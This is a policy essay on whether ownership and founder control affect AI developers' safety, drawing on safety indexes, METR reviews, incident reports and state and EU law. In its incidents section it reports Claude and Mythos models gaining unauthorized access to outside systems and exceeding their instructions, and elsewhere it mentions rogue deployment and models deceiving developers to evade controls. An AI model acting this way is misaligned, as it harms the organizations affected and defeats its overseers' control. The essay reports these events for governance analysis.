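The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

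On this measure, the mission-bound developers did no better than the others. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat in February had done particular harm by undermining safety frameworks across the industry. xAI is not among the four because it had made no comparable promise to weaken; the reviewers found no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to its release decisions.

A pilot study by METR, an organization that assesses the risks of advanced AI, also separates xAI from the other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study, which METR ran in early 2026 on the AI agents that developers use internally, and xAI did not. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without the developer's permission or control. Zuckerberg's control evidently did not prevent Meta from letting outsiders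 examine a sensitive risk. The four participants have very different owners, so willingness to take part may depend more on a company's leaders or on outside pressure than on who owns the company.

### Incidents and the search for them

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

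Anthropic reported three of these cases in July, after searching about 141,000 test records. That search had missed some records, and staff found the fourth case in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Any developer could agree to an outside review like this, whoever controls the company.

In another case, a government body reported the problem first. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had exceeded its instructions in 9 of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general release models were off. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October.

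These reports make Anthropic look worse than a company that never searched its records. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents, finds 80% of them and publishes all 8. Another has 30, finds 10% and publishes all 3. Anyone counting published incidents would conclude that the second developer was safer, although it had three times as many serious incidents.

The Index has the opposite bias, because it rewards disclosure. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, including one for whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Reviewers could miss good safety practices at a secretive company and give a high grade to an open one that describes weak practices clearly. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

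### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR later examined one company's safety claims in more depth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Its reasons are that the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

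Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found that the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

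This kind of reassurance has little to do with good governance. A model that is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe would be about as safe at a company run by a careless founder. The reassurance will also weaken as models improve, and Anthropic will then have to rely more on the safeguards that METR found less convincing.

The October review also had limits, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published in November and dealt with the risks of AI automating AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early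 warning threshold by July.

The reviews show that Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, has not demonstrated that its methods would work on a much more capable model. They do not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals, since METR would have to examine similar claims from the other companies, with similar access, to make that comparison. xAI's weak testing suggests that xAI would struggle to produce a report of this kind.

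### The November statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a signed public attack on the company's reputation. The statement declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. It also said Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety promises and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

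About 430 people had signed by the following evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*). They included Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the theory of amoral drift, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories rarely agree about AI, since they range from safety researchers to people who want to build it as fast as possible. Some have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

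Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement, four months after his institute's Index ranked Anthropic first. These positions are compatible because Anthropic's C+ was the best of a poor set of grades, and the statement's introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as being in the same race. The main complaint is that Anthropic alone presents itself as a safety company.

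The charges vary in strength. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, and Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus supports the charge that it is racing. The charge that its lobbying was self-serving is harder to establish, because a company can sincerely support a rule that also helps it. The number and variety of signatories show how widely people distrust Anthropic, but add no evidence about its conduct.

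Responding to safety critics, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that careful development could succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision. This general answer does not address the lobbying or the lost promise to pause. Amodei came closer to doing so on the day of the listing, when he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, NPR reported. That goes much further than the terms Anthropic adopted in February, under which it promises a delay only in certain competitive situations. If he meant his statement as a commitment, Anthropic should put it in its policy.

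### Why control may not explain the grades

Five companies are too few to test whether control affects safety. Even if control made no difference and the companies ranked in random order, the two mission-bound developers would take the top two places, the best possible result for them, one time in ten. Excluding Google DeepMind, which is neither mission-bound nor run by a controlling founder, weakens the test further, because the same result would then occur by chance one time in six.

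The grades also count corporate structure directly. One governance indicator is whether a company has enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, so a mission-bound developer can gain points for its charter alone. Leaving out the governance area changes none of the five scores by more than about 0.15 and does not change the ranking. Structure could still affect the remaining grades, because the criteria for safety frameworks include independent oversight and the reviewers knew which company they were grading.

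A more serious problem is that the founders' beliefs may have produced both the structure and the conduct. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. The founders hired most of their early staff from people already worried about AI, and had a safety team before they had a product. They would probably have tested their models carefully at an ordinary company too. The trust may have had some effect of its own, but comparing Anthropic with xAI cannot separate that effect from the founders' influence.

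A better test would follow a company whose structure changed while its leaders stayed the same. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under Altman, and its grade then fell from C+ to C. The drop is weak evidence that the restructuring affected safety, because the institute had changed its indicators and OpenAI's new score was only 0.02 below the threshold for a C+. Anthropic's share offering may provide better evidence, if later assessments use the same indicators.

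Anthropic could be classed as either mission-bound or founder-controlled. According to NPR, its seven founders can dissolve the company's trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, so the trust could be seen as one the founders have chosen to keep. If Anthropic is classed as founder-controlled, the highest grade in the Index would belong to a founder-controlled company.

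### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the five to fit into either type. Two founders hold most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but a hired chief executive runs it. No trust or nonprofit has power to protect a safety mission. Google DeepMind scored 2.01, much closer to OpenAI's 2.28 than to the 1.32 of Meta, which also lacks a mission guardian. This suggests that decent safety practices do not require one.

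Alphabet's example also counts against the idea that founders' votes are harmful in themselves. The gap between its grade and Meta's could exist because Alphabet separates voting control from management. It could equally come from Google DeepMind's long history as a research laboratory, Google's wealth, or the views of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who has said he would support a pause in AI development.

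The reviewers' main criticism of Google DeepMind was that they could not identify any internal body able to halt a release without its executives' agreement. Its tests earned the same C+ as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so a developer can evidently test its models about as well as they do without mission guardians. But Google DeepMind lacks someone independent who could act on a worrying result if the executives wanted to go ahead.

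## Studies of ownership in industries already under safety regulation

Studies of banks, nuclear plants and nursing homes are a better test of whether ownership affects safety than studies of financial performance or of the few AI developers. There are many of these institutions, they have different kinds of owner, and those in the same country face broadly the same safety rules. If some owners still cause more harm than others, the rules have left important decisions to owners.

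These studies mostly compare owners who differ in how strongly they pursue profit, and none compares a founder with a mission guardian. They are still relevant to AI because mission-bound structures are meant to weaken the profit motive.

### Banks

A bank's owners can expect to gain from a risk that loses money on average. Suppose a bank has $5 million of its owners' money and $95 million of deposits that the government insures. Safe loans would bring in $102 million, leaving the owners $7 million after they repay depositors. Riskier loans would bring in either $110 million or $85 million, with equal probability. The average is $97.5 million, but the owners would get $15 million if the loans succeeded and nothing if they failed, or $7.5 million on average. They would therefore prefer the risky loans, and the government would cover the $10 million shortfall if those loans failed.

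Regulators try to prevent this by making owners put in more of their own money. If the owners had supplied $15 million of the $100 million, the safe loans would leave them $17 million and the risky ones an average of $12.5 million, so they would choose the safe loans.

Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, compared banks under different national rules and found that banks took more risk when shareholders had more power relative to managers. The effects of capital requirements, deposit insurance and limits on banks' activities also depended on ownership, so much that the same rule could be associated with less risk at one bank and more at another. One possible reason is that powerful owners who have to supply more capital push the bank into riskier loans to restore their returns.

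Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, examined how the characteristics of large banks in 2006 related to their stock returns during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. According to Todesco, in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*, the sample had 164 banks from 32 countries, each with assets of more than $50 billion. The banks lost 52% of their market value on average. The worst-performing quarter of the banks lost 85%, although their shares had returned 39% in 2006, compared with 26% for the quarter that later performed best.

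Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis. The measure covered features such as board independence, size, transparency and committees, which investors usually regard as signs of good governance. Beltratti and Stulz think these boards may have favored risks that the market was rewarding at the time. In an earlier draft, they rightly argued that banks could not have picked their boards in anticipation of the crisis (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009). But a bank with an aggressive strategy might have attracted investors who wanted such a board, in which case the board was not the cause of the poor performance.

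This matters for proposals to restrain founders with independent directors, because a director can be independent of the chief executive and still want what shareholders want. If investors rewarded speed, a Meta board that answered to ordinary shareholders might release models sooner than Zuckerberg would.

The evidence on large owners is mixed. In slides about their study, Beltratti and Stulz reported no significant difference in returns during the crisis between banks with a controlling shareholder, defined as one with more than 10% of the shares, and other banks. Banks in which insiders owned more shares seemed to take less risk before the crisis, which is hard to reconcile with Laeven and Levine's finding that banks with more powerful shareholders took more risk.

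A large personal stake did not make chief executives careful, either. *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?* (Stulz, 2012) describes research by Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, which found that American banks did worse in the crisis when their chief executives had more money in the company's stock. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had the largest stake, about $1.06 billion, followed by Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, with about $912 million. Lehman went bankrupt in 2008, and Bear Stearns avoided bankruptcy only through an emergency sale. Stulz concluded that such executives took these risks because they expected them to benefit shareholders as well as themselves. Musk's large stake in SpaceX would likewise not help if he misjudged the danger.

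Beltratti and Stulz found no systematic evidence that stricter regulation helped banks in the crisis, except that banks did better in countries that restricted the businesses they could enter. Those banks had not looked safer in 2006, so the restrictions may simply have kept them out of activities that later collapsed. The study measured regulators' formal powers, not how actively they used them.

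Stock returns measure only what shareholders lost. Laeven reports that government rescues cost as much as 40.7% of a year's national output in Ireland, and taxpayers bore that cost whether or not they had owned bank shares.

### Nuclear plants

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. The rest stayed with utilities whose prices regulators set. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety.

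Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that changed owners with reactors that did not. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold. In a summary of the research, Hausman lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output rose by about 10 percentage points over the same period, so the safety improvement did not come from running the reactors less.

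Hausman's explanation is that a shutdown costs an independent owner a lot of money. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its production costs. It makes $480,000 a day, so a 60-day shutdown costs nearly $29 million. Maintenance that lowers the chance of such a shutdown by 20 percentage points is worth about $5.8 million to the owner, before counting any repairs it avoids. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less reason to pay for that maintenance.

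In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reexamined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns and corrected what they considered errors in data and method. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply. Still, neither study found that safety had become worse under the new owners, which contradicts the fear that a stronger profit motive always makes a dangerous industry less safe.

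Hausman acknowledges that the finding has limits. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a meltdown, so she assumed that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a catastrophic one. The profit motive also encouraged safety only because a strong regulator could shut down an unsafe plant. And an owner about to close a plant has few future profits to protect, so it may skip repairs.

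### Nursing homes

Private equity firms buy businesses largely with borrowed money, usually to sell them within three to seven years. Their fund managers typically keep 20% of the profits. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to patients after such firms bought American nursing homes.

Gupta and colleagues studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes from 2000 to 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. To measure deaths, they followed 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the government health insurance program for older people. About one in six died during the stay or in the 90 days after it. They found that after a purchase, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, relative to homes that private equity firms did not buy.

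This comparison probably understates the harm, because the homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase. To correct for that, Gupta and colleagues used how far patients lived from a private equity home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and those who lived relatively near a private equity home were about as healthy as those who lived farther away. Living five miles closer to a private equity home, relative to the nearest alternative, raised the chance of going to one by 2.6 percentage points. Using only the differences in choice that came from distance, they estimated that going to a private equity home raised the chance of death by about two percentage points, or 11%. If that figure applies to everyone who stayed in one, private equity ownership caused about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years, about seven times as many as the simpler comparison would imply.

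The study's staffing results are its most useful findings for thinking about regulation. After a purchase, registered nurses, who have the most training, provided about 10% more hours per patient. Nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, provided about 3% fewer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that managers may have wanted to protect medical quality, or that they could not easily cut registered nurses because regulators monitor their staffing closely. To qualify for Medicare payments, a home must have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours a day. If the second explanation is right, the owners complied with the rule and saved money on care it did not cover.

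Staffing can explain only part of the estimated increase in deaths. Gupta and colleagues use other research to calculate that the cut in daily care would raise mortality by about a quarter of a percentage point, far less than their main estimate of two points. Either other changes caused most of the increase or the main estimate is too high. Some patients did no worse, or slightly better, in private equity homes. Earlier studies, which covered fewer purchases, mostly found little decline in quality, and two studies found that these homes did as well as others or better during the Covid-19 pandemic.

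The comparison also covers only for-profit homes, so it shows what may happen when the profit motive becomes stronger and more short-term, but not whether a charity would have run the homes better.

### Why the results differ

The three industries fit a simple rule. Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *p*. If an accident would cost the owner *L*, a profit-seeking owner will pay for the measure when *c* is less than *pL*. If an accident would cost everyone a total of *H*, the measure is worth having when *c* is less than *pH*. Ownership matters most when *c* is between *pL* and *pH*, because an owner interested only in profit will not pay for the measure, but one who cares about outsiders might.

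*L* is large for an ordinary failure at a nuclear plant, because the reactor stops, the owner loses revenue at once, and the regulator may keep the plant closed. It is small for poor care at a nursing home, because the government provides about three-quarters of an average home's revenue at daily rates that do not depend on quality, and patients seldom respond to published ratings. Inspectors noticed the decline in care after private equity purchases and gave the homes worse ratings, but the decline cost the owners little.

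For a bank, *L* cannot exceed what the owners have invested, however large the losses to taxpayers. Capital requirements raise *L*, but the owners can still use the bank's choice of loans to add risk that the requirements do not measure.

A rule can remove the owner's choice by requiring a particular safeguard, or it can raise *L* through fines and shutdowns. Both methods depend on someone detecting violations. Ownership therefore still matters where the rule requires judgement, where inspectors cannot see the result, or where the penalty is smaller than the harm.

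### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers face both kinds of incentive. If a model deletes customers' files or goes offline, customers notice and leave, so even an owner who cares only about profit has reason to prevent it. Decisions about how long to test for dangerous capabilities resemble nursing care more than reactor shutdowns, because customers cannot tell if a developer spent two weeks or two months testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and a shorter test may have no visible consequence for years.

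The nursing home evidence also suggests that a developer might respond to partial rules by cutting work the rules don't cover. If a regulator checked only that a company had published a safety framework and run certain tests, the company could do both and still cut the people who investigate unexpected results. A mission guardian would be most useful for protecting work that outsiders cannot measure, provided it had its own way to learn about cuts.

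The incentive Hausman describes also applies to owners of existing plants, who earn more when the plants run steadily. It fits a developer securing an existing service better than one deciding whether to launch a new model. A reactor owner who stops for repairs loses some weeks of revenue, while an AI developer that stops may lose its lead to a rival. A developer that expects to fail if it falls behind is more like the owner of a plant about to close, because both have little future profit to lose by taking a risk.

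Banks, reactors and nursing homes have inspectors, long records of accidents and fairly settled standards, which limit what owners can decide. AI has much less of this, so ownership probably matters more there. Nuclear power was once in the same position. According to a *Book review* on LessWrong of a history of nuclear safety, the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress charged in 1954 with both promoting and regulating civilian reactors, had no past accidents to learn from. It therefore imagined the worst realistic accident and asked designers to prove that their reactors would remain safe if it happened. An AI regulator could ask developers for the same kind of proof, but it would have to rely on tests that often cannot establish whether a model has a dangerous ability.

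The largest difference may be the size of the possible harm. In the earlier example of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, a three-month delay cost $17 billion and benefited shareholders if it lowered the chance of a ruinous accident by more than 1.1 percentage points. If the accident would do $15 trillion of damage in total, including the loss of the company, the delay benefits society as a whole if it lowers the chance by more than about 0.11 points. A reduction of 0.5 points would be worth $75 billion to society but only $7.5 billion to shareholders, which is less than the cost of the delay, so an owner who cared only about profit would release the model without waiting.

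Fines and lawsuits cannot close this gap, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A regulator would have to require the delay before any accident happened. Otherwise the public would depend on whoever controls the developer to accept a $9.5 billion loss for other people's benefit.

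## What AI rules leave to those who control a company

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier model. California requires large developers to publish safety rules and follow them, and New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. The federal government has mostly obtained voluntary promises. European Union regulators can go further and restrict or withdraw a model.

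### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover how the company reviews these matters before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The law lets each company choose its own danger thresholds but requires it to follow the framework it publishes. If the company breaks the framework or makes false statements about it, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million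 per violation.

This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a precise limit is easier to enforce than a general intention. They can also weaken their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, a developer could delete a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives at immediate risk. The definition is narrow. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, and they also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A similar break-in would probably count only if it caused enormous damage, or if the models deceived their developer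 to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

SB 53 may help mission guardians most by protecting whistleblowers. A developer cannot punish employees who work on safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general or to a manager with authority to fix it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for these reports. They must share the reports with their directors at least once a quarter, except with any director a report accuses. The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust would hear about some problems that executives might prefer to keep quiet. Meta's directors would too, but they need Zuckerberg's support to keep their seats.

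New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same language. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office can write further rules. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

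The original act was much stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that its maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. It also banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the final version does not. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The ban would have let a court judge whether a release was unreasonably risky, while the final law mainly lets it judge whether the company followed its own procedures.

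New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). This resembles a license, but the company only has to file information and pay its share of the office's costs. The statement must identify owners of 5% or more. If the office counts only economic ownership, a statement from Anthropic would name Amazon and Google but neither the trust nor any of the seven founders, who each own less than 2%. The office could fix this omission by asking companies who holds the votes.

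The fines in both states are tiny for companies of this size. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, $1 million is about eight minutes of sales. Bad publicity and the risk of a wider investigation probably matter more to a large developer than the fine.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer is based. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

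These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of sales. The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

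California makes developers publish reports about their models, while the EU Act has them send comparable information directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU approach lets regulators see material too sensitive to publish, but it gives outsiders less chance to notice if the regulators miss something.

Of the three laws, only the EU Act requires developers to reduce severe risks to a standard they did not write themselves. But it does not require them to get approval before a release, and a company can launch in the United States first and in Europe later.

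### Federal promises and proposals

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Under the accord, developers should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an independent outside auditor. An independent committee of the board should then receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

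The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

On December 3 the companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

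The board committee would be a bigger change at SpaceX than at the other companies, because SpaceX's prospectus did not provide for a safety committee. Zuckerberg has said that boards will independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). But at both SpaceX and Meta, the founder can replace the directors who review the reports. OpenAI already has a body that can act on a bad report, and Anthropic has a board majority that its founders cannot remove.

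The federal government also tests some models before release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to give early versions of their models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order in June 2026 led to a wider review process, which is also voluntary. Advocacy groups complained in September that the government had not published the terms of that process (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)), so outsiders cannot tell what happens when a model does badly.

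Congress could replace these promises with law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals, none enacted. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.

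Other federal action could weaken existing rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A White House proposal would have Congress override such laws, but Congress had not enacted it by July 2026 (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). If Congress overrode state laws without imposing strong federal duties in their place, American developers would have even more discretion than they do now.

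### Which decisions the rules reach

The table covers the laws of California, New York and the EU, and leaves out the voluntary accord.

| Decision | Fixed by rule | Disclosed, but left to the company | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | In the EU, notifying regulators of a very large model | Which capabilities count as dangerous | Whether to train it, and how soon |
| Releasing it to customers | Publishing a report by the release date; in the EU, testing and reducing severe risks | Danger thresholds, test results and the use of outside assessors | Whether to wait longer than the framework requires |
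| Releasing its weights | The same duties as for other releases | The same information as for other releases | Whether to accept that nobody can recall the copies |
| Using it internally | Having a policy for the risks and sending the state summaries of any assessments | How the company judges and manages those risks | How much work to give it, and how quickly |
| Pausing | Obeying any pause rule in the company's own framework | The reason for changing that rule | Whether to have such a rule, or to pause without one |

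These laws give little special treatment to releasing weights. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so publishing weights and opening a chatbot to customers both require the same report, even though a company can shut down a chatbot the next day but can't recall published weights. Zuckerberg's changing views on open weights therefore matter about as much as they did before these laws.

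Internal use is becoming more important as AI does more of its developers' research. California expects summaries of any risk assessments every three months, but lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential, and SB 53 does not let the state order a company to stop using a model. A rule that applies only at release also comes too late for accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

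Voting control and mission guardians matter most in decisions about training and pausing, which the laws barely regulate. Both state legislatures accepted that they were leaving a lot to companies, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The final New York act, published by the New York State Senate, includes this wording.

### A three-month delay at four companies

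Suppose a model passes every test that the law and the developer's own framework require, and its report is ready to publish. But several safety researchers have noticed odd behavior that the tests were not designed to measure, and they want three more months to investigate.

American law would allow the release to go ahead. The researchers could write to California's attorney general without losing their jobs if they had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, but a suspicion might not be enough. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines but not delay a model. The four companies differ most when the chief executive refuses a delay. Any of their chief executives could agree to one, and at Meta and SpaceX other shareholders could not punish him for it.

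At Meta, Zuckerberg's promise to let independent directors approve release criteria would not hold this model back, because it meets the criteria. The board could still vote to delay the release as a business decision. Zuckerberg could then use his voting majority to replace the directors, so the delay would last only if he decided a public fight was worse than waiting.

SpaceX's board could also vote for a delay to allow extra testing, but it could not dismiss Musk for ignoring the vote. He could remove the directors by written consent in less than a week.

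OpenAI has the clearest route to a delay. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk limits, as it is here. The committee would not have to prove that anyone had broken a rule or find a new chief executive, but it would have to hear about the odd behavior and hold out for three months against colleagues who also sit on the operating company's board.

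Anthropic would need the trust's approval only if its case for release relied heavily on the risk from other companies' models. Otherwise the researchers would have to persuade a majority of the board, where the trust fills four of the seven seats when none is vacant. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly leaves such release decisions to the board. Delaware law lets the board step in anyway, but directors who have to assert their authority during a launch will be slower than a committee that already has it. If the board voted for a delay, the founders could not reverse it by removing the trust's directors.

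At any of these companies, the decision to delay a launch could depend on money. Sharma recommends that the finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, including the continuing computing bills and the effect on staff pay. None of the three laws requires this modeling, but a board that has already planned for the cost will find it easier to listen to the researchers.

### Whether regulation makes corporate form secondary

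One view is that corporate form matters only because the rules are weak. If a regulator had to approve every release, neither Zuckerberg nor OpenAI's committee could release a model that the regulator rejected. If developers also had to pay for the harm they caused, even an owner who cared only about profit would want to prevent it. On this view, reformers should focus on public rules, because a trust can be captured or abolished and a founder can change his mind.

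The opposing view is that whoever controls a company also influences the rules and decides how the company behaves where the rules leave it a choice. California and New York both cut their maximum fines by 90% before their laws took effect, so the bargaining over a law can matter as much as the decision to pass one. Companies take part in that bargaining, and their leaders decide which side to take. Musk, for example, backed California's stricter 2024 bill, which the governor later vetoed.

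It is also hard to compel companies to be candid with regulators. A regulator usually learns about a frontier model from tests the company designed and documents it wrote. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses those made reasonably and in good faith, and companies can redact public reports to protect trade secrets and security. A developer could obey the law without ever looking for unwelcome results. Mission guardians with their own access to staff could push the company to disclose more, while a founder's employees may hesitate to tell a regulator something the founder would not welcome.

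Companies also choose differently when a standard is optional. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the AI Act's duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Founder control alone doesn't explain why some companies did less than they were asked to, because two founders hold most of the votes at Google's parent company and Google signed the whole code. Meta and xAI also made different choices from each other, so the leaders' own views probably explain at least part of the pattern.

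The second view describes the present better because the United States does not yet have the approval and liability that the first view relies on. A strong law from Congress could make the first view mostly right, but some difference would remain.

In the earlier model of five companies that could each release a harmful system, the chance that at least one does so is 58% if one person decides at each company and 7% if seven independent judges vote at each. Suppose the companies also need approval from a regulator who makes the same kind of error as a single judge, independently of the companies, and so wrongly approves this type of system 15.9% of the time. The chances fall to 9.2% and 1.1%. The regulator reduces the gap from 51 percentage points to 8, but a harmful release is still about eight times as likely when one person decides at each company. If the regulator relied on the companies'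 own tests, its errors would be less independent of theirs and it would help less.

### Rules that would narrow the gap

Corporate form would matter least under a rule that required a regulator's approval before a company launched a model, released its weights or used it extensively in-house. The regulator would need its own testers and the power to refuse approval without first proving that a disaster was likely. The company could still be free to decide whether to train a stronger model, so the regulator might also need to review the largest training runs before they start.

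Requiring every frontier developer by law to have an independent safety committee would probably have the next largest effect. The committee would need the power to halt a release, direct access to staff, and members whom neither a founder nor investors could dismiss over a disagreement. Meta and SpaceX would then have a check like OpenAI's, and Anthropic's directors would not have to work out their authority during a crisis. The accord calls for a committee but does not protect its members from such dismissal. Corporate law usually leaves these matters to the states and to each company's charter, so Congress would have to override both.

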